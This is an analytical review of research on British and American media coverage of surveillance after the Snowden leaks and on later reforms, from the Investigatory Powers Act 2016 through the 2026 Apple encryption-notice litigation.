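Newspapers named the public as a target of surveillance less often than blogs did, partly because they devoted a larger share of their stories to spying on leaders (25.1%, against 9.2% on blogs). But when foreign leaders are removed from both sets of targets, the public still makes up only about 30% of the remaining targets in newspapers, compared with 49% on blogs.

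The word "invisibility" in the article's title is too strong, because newspapers named the public as a target of surveillance 115 times, almost as often as foreign leaders (126) and terrorists (120). Ordinary people were much less visible as speakers than as targets.

### Were the blogs a fair comparison?

Many of the blogs specialised in technology, and their writers and readers probably cared more about online privacy than most people did. The Huffington Post, a general news site, is a closer match for a newspaper. It carried 34 critical mentions and 21 supportive ones, a much narrower margin than the 156 to 63 across all the blogs. ConservativeHome was evenly split. Part of the contrast with newspapers therefore probably comes from the subjects and politics of the blogs sampled.

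Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues attribute the contrast to bloggers' more personal and opinionated style, which they argue lets bloggers decide what a story is about instead of deferring to officials. The project could not test whether blogs used different sources, because coders disagreed too often about them. In a check of 23 blog stories, agreement fell below the usual 80% threshold for sources, angles and the words used for surveillance. The newspaper figures are more reliable, since agreement in a separate check of 53 stories passed the threshold for opinions, targets and sources.

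Blogs also had fewer readers. Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of online news consumption in which 59% of respondents had read news articles in the past week and 14% had read blogs.

### Why critical journalists might write uncritical stories

Between October and December 2015, the team interviewed 11 journalists who had covered surveillance. Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues found them more critical than the coverage. John Naughton, an Observer columnist, thought British journalists had "essentially bought the rationalizations and justifications of the authorities". Geoff White of Channel 4 News objected to politicians who spoke of "just metadata", and thought metadata deserved the same protection as content. He also feared that sources might stop calling journalists if the police could obtain their phone records. But John Lloyd of the Financial Times considered bulk collection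 "perfectly acceptable, indeed necessary" as long as there was oversight.

Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues attribute the difference to journalists' reliance on official sources. Reporters are supposed to keep their own opinions out of a story, so they quote the opinions of sources instead. Politicians are authoritative and easy to quote, and they often define what the story is about before anyone else can comment, so critics have to respond on those terms. According to a theory called indexing, the range of opinion in the news follows the range of disagreement among officials, so when the main politicians agree about surveillance, reporters find little conflict to cover. The Merkel story fits this theory because newspapers became more critical when surveillance caused trouble between governments.

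The interviews are weaker evidence of a conflict between journalists' views and their work. At most five of the 11 interviewees are listed as working for a newspaper in the sample, and the others came from outlets such as Sky News and The Economist. The critical journalists may not be the ones who wrote the uncritical stories.

Counting politicians as sources also doesn't show what they said. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, told the Guardian that the public "deserves to know" about espionage, and a member of the European Parliament condemned spying between European countries. Neither article breaks down the opinions by type of source, so readers can't check how much of the support for surveillance came from politicians.

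Journalists' reliance on officials explains opinion pieces least well, since nobody expects a columnist to be neutral. The most enthusiastic passages that Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues quote came from opinion pieces, including one by a Sun columnist who felt "comforted, not threatened" by people sifting through data. In *Justifying surveillance* (2017), Wahl-Jorgensen and Jones studied opinion journalism separately and found that it overwhelmingly helped to legitimise mass surveillance.

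In *The Sorry Tale of British Journalism and our Right to Privacy*, Bakir and McStay (2018) add political sympathy and self-censorship to the possible causes. Sympathy between newspapers and the government could explain why The Times and the i differed although both quoted politicians. As for self-censorship, a former editor of the Independent wrote that if MI5 warned against publishing the leaks, "who am I to disbelieve them?" The government also put direct pressure on the Guardian, whose staff destroyed hard drives containing the files in July 2013 while GCHQ supervised. Bakir and McStay believe that a less one-sided debate might have made the Investigatory Powers Act less severe.

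### Television and the American press

In the project's study of broadcast news, *Surveillance discourse in UK broadcasting since the Snowden revelations*, Lischka reports that supporters of surveillance, often from the government, explicitly named terrorist threats, while opponents spoke more generally about civil liberties. Viewers rarely heard the opponents' arguments from journalists or campaign groups, and very rarely from citizens. Lischka concludes that broadcasts left unclear what people stood to lose from more surveillance. Broadcasters could have explained this better, but it was difficult because a database, unlike a bombing, produces no pictures.

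*The Snowden Revelations and the Networked Fourth Estate* (Russell and Waisbord, 2017) tracked the story in the United States through six outlets from June 2013 to June 2014. It looked for "flashpoints", periods when coverage surged in several kinds of media at once. A typical flashpoint began with a leak in a major newspaper, followed by responses from officials and companies, and then by hearings or court rulings. The New York Times published 119 stories in June 2013 and 27 in September, before new leaks and hearings revived its coverage in October.

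Both large American newspapers in the study relied on elite sources but reached different opinions. The New York Times ran columns attacking the NSA, while nearly every opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal during the first weeks defended surveillance. Coverage that relies on elite sources can evidently include fierce argument when the elite is divided, as indexing theory would predict.

Smaller outlets broadened the discussion. The Verge explained the technology, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected the leaked documents and taught readers how to protect themselves. Their coverage still rose and fell with that of the major newspapers, which supplied much of the blogs' material. This complicates the contrast between newspapers that normalise surveillance and blogs that contest it. Snowden had taken the files to established newspapers because he wanted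 front-page coverage.

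## Did reform after Snowden restrain surveillance or confirm it?

The Investigatory Powers Act became law on 29 November 2016, three and a half years after the first leaks. It put most of the state's surveillance powers into one statute and required judges to approve the most intrusive warrants. The government, and broadly the official reviewers who had criticised the old law, held that the agencies would keep the powers they needed and the public could now read what they were. In *Enabling Digital Citizenship?*, Hintz and Brown (2017) agreed that the law had become more transparent but argued that Parliament had confirmed the collection of data more than it had restricted it. In *What Changed After Snowden?*, Wizner (2017) was more hopeful about the United States, where he thought the leaks had strengthened the institutions that can challenge an intelligence agency.

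### From the leaks to the Act

Before 2016, surveillance powers were scattered across several statutes, some too vague for anyone to tell from them what the agencies were doing. MI5, for example, had collected telephone metadata in bulk since 2005 under a clause of the Telecommunications Act 1984, and the government admitted this only in November 2015.

The government had reasons besides Snowden to pass a new law. An EU directive had required phone and internet companies to keep metadata about their customers, until the EU's highest court struck it down in April 2014. That July the government rushed a replacement, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, through Parliament in about a week. The act was due to expire at the end of 2016, so ministers would have needed another law by then anyway. The Conservatives also had an older plan to make companies record people's internet use,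 which critics called the "snooper's charter". Their coalition partners, the Liberal Democrats, had blocked it, but Conservative ministers revived it the morning after they won the May 2015 election.

The leaks did make many of the court challenges possible, because campaigners now knew which programmes to challenge. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled in 2015 that the arrangements for receiving data from the NSA had been unlawful while the rules were secret. In a ruling on GCHQ's spying on human rights organisations, the tribunal accepted the interception itself, but found that GCHQ had kept one group's messages too long and had skipped an internal procedure before examining another's. Hintz and Brown overstate this ruling when they say it found the spying unlawful. In July 2015 the High Court also found part of the 2014 data retention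 act unlawful, after two MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged it.

Three reviews that year criticised the law more than the agencies. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee wanted a single new act but would have let ministers continue to authorise warrants. David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, called the existing framework "undemocratic" and "intolerable" and wanted judges to authorise warrants, though he accepted bulk collection. RUSI said the agencies needed a "democratic licence" and proposed that a judge check ministers' decisions on national security warrants. In *The Post-Snowden Surveillance Policy Turmoil*, Hintz and Dencik (2015) were cautiously optimistic that Anderson's report marked the start of real change.

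Hintz and Brown date the draft bill to October 2015, but the Home Secretary, Theresa May, presented it to the Commons on 4 November. She introduced the full bill on 1 March 2016, and MPs passed it by 444 votes to 69 in June.

### What the Act allows and how it limits it

The Act allows the agencies to intercept communications, obtain metadata and hack devices in bulk, and to hold large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. The agencies were already doing most of this. The main addition was the "internet connection record", which shows the online services a customer's device has contacted, but not the individual pages. The government can order companies to keep these records for up to a year.

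The central safeguard is the "double lock". A minister issues a warrant, but except in urgent cases it takes effect only after a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, approves it. A new Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects how the agencies use their powers. Bulk interception must be aimed mainly at communications of people overseas, and analysts need a further warrant to read the messages of somebody known to be in Britain.

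Describing surveillance powers in statute is a stronger answer to Snowden than critics often allow, because the public can then debate those powers and campaigners can challenge them in court without waiting for a leak. Even a director of a digital rights coalition told Hintz and Brown that the bill was "the most transparent bit of legislation that Britain's ever had", but also thought its main purpose was to justify what the agencies had previously done in secret. A member of the House of Lords compared the bill to pulling down a skirt after showing one's ankles.

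Hintz and Brown give surprisingly little weight to the double lock. They mention the new judges only in a footnote, where they note that the arrangement falls short of what some interviewees wanted. It is limited, since the judges review the minister's decision instead of making their own, and they have rarely refused a warrant. But before 2016 a minister could authorise bulk interception without asking a judge, so the double lock does restrict how the agencies use their powers, even though it took none of the main ones away.

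### Who shaped the law?

Hintz and Brown reviewed policy documents, public statements and court decisions, and interviewed 13 people between August 2015 and February 2016. They spoke to three politicians, three people from security and law enforcement, three from industry, three campaigners and one official from an oversight body.

The interviewees disagreed about when surveillance begins. Most thought it starts when data is collected, but those from the security sector thought it starts only when somebody looks at the data. This matters to the argument about bulk collection because, on the second view, GCHQ can collect millions of messages while putting only a few people under surveillance. A retired intelligence official said that after a suicide bombing, investigators need to know whom the bomber had been phoning over the previous months. A former MP replied that lots of cases also involve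 pencils, so the frequent use of bulk data doesn't make it essential.

Encryption caused the least disagreement. All the interviewees valued it, and many saw risks in weakening it, though a police officer said encryption made investigations harder. Nobody ruled out hacking one suspect's device under proper controls, but many objected to bulk hacking, which can affect thousands of people and is hard to contain.

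Hintz and Brown found that the security agencies had the best access to the reform process. The Home Office, which is responsible for domestic security, ran the process, while the Ministry of Justice, which dealt with civil liberties, was outside it. Industry was also consulted early but felt ignored. Campaigners had become respected participants, although one worried that some were growing more accepting of bulk collection.

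The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The former MP, a Liberal Democrat whose party had blocked the earlier bill, is the source for all the claims that the agencies had a "hotline" to lawmakers, that a senior Home Office official acted as their advocate and that the government pressed MPs to defend them. Hintz and Brown also cite the one-year limit on data retention, which a former intelligence official said the National Crime Agency had suggested. But British rules had used a 12-month period since 2009, so keeping it doesn't show much new influence.

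The interviews also ended before the full bill reached Parliament, where it changed more than Hintz and Brown suggest. MPs and peers won a general duty to consider privacy, a higher threshold for using internet connection records and an independent review of the bulk powers. Anderson carried out that review and found a proven operational case for every bulk power except bulk hacking. He considered the case for bulk hacking distinct but not yet proven, and Parliament kept it along with the other powers.

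### Eight forces

Hintz and Dencik (2016), in *The politics of surveillance policy*, written while the bill was still before Parliament, identify eight forces behind it.

| Force | How it affected the bill |
|---|---|
| Government and coalitions | The Liberal Democrats held back new powers until the Conservatives won a majority |
| Policy norms | British reviewers and UN rapporteurs called for clearer law and more privacy |
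| Court rulings | Judges found existing rules unlawful, so ministers had to revise them |
| Campaign groups | They brought lawsuits and expertise but few mass protests |
| Technology | Stronger encryption made spying harder, and ministers demanded access |
| Companies | Internet firms worried about losing users' trust and opposed the government |
| Media coverage | Much of the press justified surveillance |
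| Public opinion | The public's muted response put little pressure on ministers |

The courts and reviewers made a new law hard to avoid, but they objected mostly to secrecy and weak authorisation. Ministers could fix both without giving up any powers. The 2015 election then gave control of the bill to a party that wanted more powers, and Hintz and Dencik argue that neither newspapers nor voters made pursuing them politically risky.

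This is a convincing account of how pressure for reform could produce a law that expanded surveillance. It is less useful for deciding which forces mattered most, since Hintz and Dencik do not weigh them. The press may have mattered less than they suggest, because pro-surveillance opinions had only a small lead in newspapers. They also do not list terrorism as a separate force, although they attribute new surveillance laws in France and Denmark to attacks there. Nine days after May presented the draft bill, terrorists killed 130 people in Paris, which must have made MPs more reluctant to vote against it.

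### Is this an authoritarian practice?

Hintz and Milan (2018) go much further in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, arguing that surveillance in Western democracies is both authoritarian and illiberal. They draw on the political scientist Marlies Glasius's idea that democracies can have authoritarian practices without being authoritarian states. A practice is authoritarian if it sabotages accountability, typically through secrecy, and illiberal if it infringes a person's autonomy or dignity.

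Hintz and Milan acknowledge the objection that the Act made surveillance more open and might therefore be illiberal without being authoritarian. They answer that the accountability was superficial, because the government invited comments from many people and then ignored most of them. But a government that rejects advice is still accountable if Parliament can vote its bill down and voters can remove it. Hintz and Milan also do not discuss the judicial commissioners, who are the most direct evidence against their argument.

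MI5's handling of data is a harder test of the safeguards. In 2019, MI5 told the new commissioner about serious failures in how it stored and deleted intercepted material. The tribunal ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully between 2014 and 2019, and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries. People inside MI5 had known about problems for years, and ministers and judges had approved warrants without knowing the full facts. This looks much like sabotaged accountability, although the commissioner and the tribunal eventually exposed it. "Authoritarian" describes the secrecy before Snowden better than it does the system created in 2016, but that system still depends heavily on the agencies telling their overseers the truth.

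### Did American institutions become stronger?

Wizner compares American institutions before and after the leaks. In early 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had targeted them, and secrecy prevented them from finding out. After the Guardian published an order for Verizon's phone records, Wizner's organisation, the American Civil Liberties Union, could sue because it was a Verizon customer. A federal appeals court rejected the legal basis for the phone records programme in May 2015, and on 2 June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, the first law since 1978 to restrict the agencies' surveillance powers.

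Wizner thinks journalists and companies changed too. The New York Times had held back a story about NSA eavesdropping for more than a year at the government's request. Snowden gave his files to several news organisations, so each had to worry that a rival would publish first. Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default, which he thinks may prove the most effective check on surveillance.

Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, mocked the reforms because the agency had lost only one "little" telephone programme. Wizner replies that the strength of the institutions matters more than the number of programmes they have stopped. Later events partly support Hayden. Congress renewed the law behind PRISM in 2018 and again in 2024, when it also widened the range of businesses that must assist. Still, the American reforms, unlike the British Act, took a power away from an agency.

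### Encryption and the trouble with "balance"

Hosein (2017), in *Compromising Over Technology, Security, and Privacy*, objects to the idea that governments must balance privacy against security. His example is the 2016 dispute in which the FBI asked a court to make Apple help it unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. American officials said they supported strong encryption but not "warrant-proof" encryption, which Hosein compares to supporting drinkable water but not clean water. Security researchers agree that it is possible to build a system that lets the police in, but they think it would create unacceptable risks for everyone who uses it. The choice is then partly between two kinds of security, since a weakness that helps the police can also help thieves and foreign spies.

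Hosein's objection works well for encryption but less well for tapping cables. GCHQ can copy unencrypted traffic without making anybody's phone easier to hack, so in that case privacy and security may conflict.

*The Snowden Disclosures, Technical Standards, and the Making of Surveillance Infrastructures* (Rogers and Eden, 2017) gives an example of the risk. It draws on interviews with eight participants in 11 organisations that develop or oversee communications technology. Engineers from companies, universities and governments negotiate technical standards so that different products work together. The NSA takes part because it has a duty to protect American systems as well as to spy on foreign ones.

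In the mid-2000s the NSA promoted a method of generating the random numbers used in encryption, with a hidden weakness that let the agency work out the keys and read the messages. Cryptographers at NIST, the US standards institute, did not fully understand the method, so NIST relied on the NSA's advice when it adopted the method in 2006. The NSA also paid the security company RSA $10 million to use it. Outside researchers publicly identified the possible weakness in 2007, but NIST did not remove the method from its standard until 2015. An unknown party had meanwhile taken over the same back door in equipment made by Juniper Networks, which is the danger Hosein describes.

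The standards bodies responded unevenly. In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's basic standards, declared pervasive monitoring an attack that its engineers should try to make harder. But when one participant asked for the removal of an NSA employee who co-chaired a related research group, others defended the employee, arguing that people take part as individuals. NIST increased its annual cryptography budget by $6 million, but the NSA was spending more than $250 million a year to undermine encryption. In mobile telephony, where the law requires networks to allow wiretapping, Rogers and Eden found little debate.

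Eight interviews are too few to show how standards bodies in general behaved, but the documentary evidence about the NSA is much stronger. The engineers' response restrained surveillance in a way that the British Act did not, because tapping a cable yields much less once messages are end-to-end encrypted, regardless of what the warrant allows.

### The European court and the 2024 changes

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on 25 May 2021 that Britain's former bulk interception regime had violated the right to privacy, though it did not object to bulk interception in principle. Ministers had approved warrants without independent authorisation, applications had not set out the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. The court also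 found too little protection for journalists' material.

The judgment is final, but it concerns the law before the 2016 Act. It supports the government's view that bulk collection can be lawful with the right safeguards, and the double lock had already dealt with the lack of independent authorisation. It also undermines GCHQ's earlier claim that its work was scrupulously lawful. The interviewees disagreed about when surveillance begins; the court held that interception already interferes with privacy and that the interference grows as analysts get closer to reading the material. Hintz and Brown could fairly say that the ruling improved the procedure but left bulk collection in place.

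The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act, which became law on 25 April 2024, supports them more clearly because it expanded surveillance powers. It created a lighter regime for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and let the agencies use internet connection records to look for new suspects. The government can also require a company to tell it in advance about technical changes that might reduce the government's access to data. While a company contests a government notice, it must not make changes that would reduce existing access. The safeguards survived, as judges still have a role in approving the new powers, and Anderson had recommended several of the changes after another review.

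### The Apple dispute

Under the 2016 Act, the Home Secretary can issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company is not allowed to reveal it. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received a notice covering data stored on iCloud by users anywhere in the world. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant. Apple soon withdrew the feature from Britain instead of building a way around it.

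The government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025) refused in a judgment of 7 April. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a later court filing confirmed that the order applied to iCloud users worldwide. British officials reportedly feared that the order would be unacceptable to the United States. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had replaced it with one aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's case because circumstances had changed. Liberty (2026) announced in August that Apple had brought a second challenge.

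The government kept refusing to confirm or deny that it had given Apple a notice, but it lost that argument in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment of 19 November, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports the judges' statement that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". Privacy International and Liberty are also bringing a case, with Ian Hosein and Ben Wizner, who are almost certainly the two commentators from the Cardiff collection.

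The dispute is the best evidence so far for Hintz and Milan, because the state used a published power in secret and then fought to keep the public from finding out. It also supports Wizner, since a newspaper, a company and a court all resisted, and the court forced the government to admit the notice existed. "Known powers under clear law" is a weak description of an order whose contents remain secret, though the government can point out that the tribunal is part of the British system of oversight.

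The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple's resistance has given British users little protection, because without the feature Apple holds the keys to much of their iCloud data and can hand it over when it receives a warrant.
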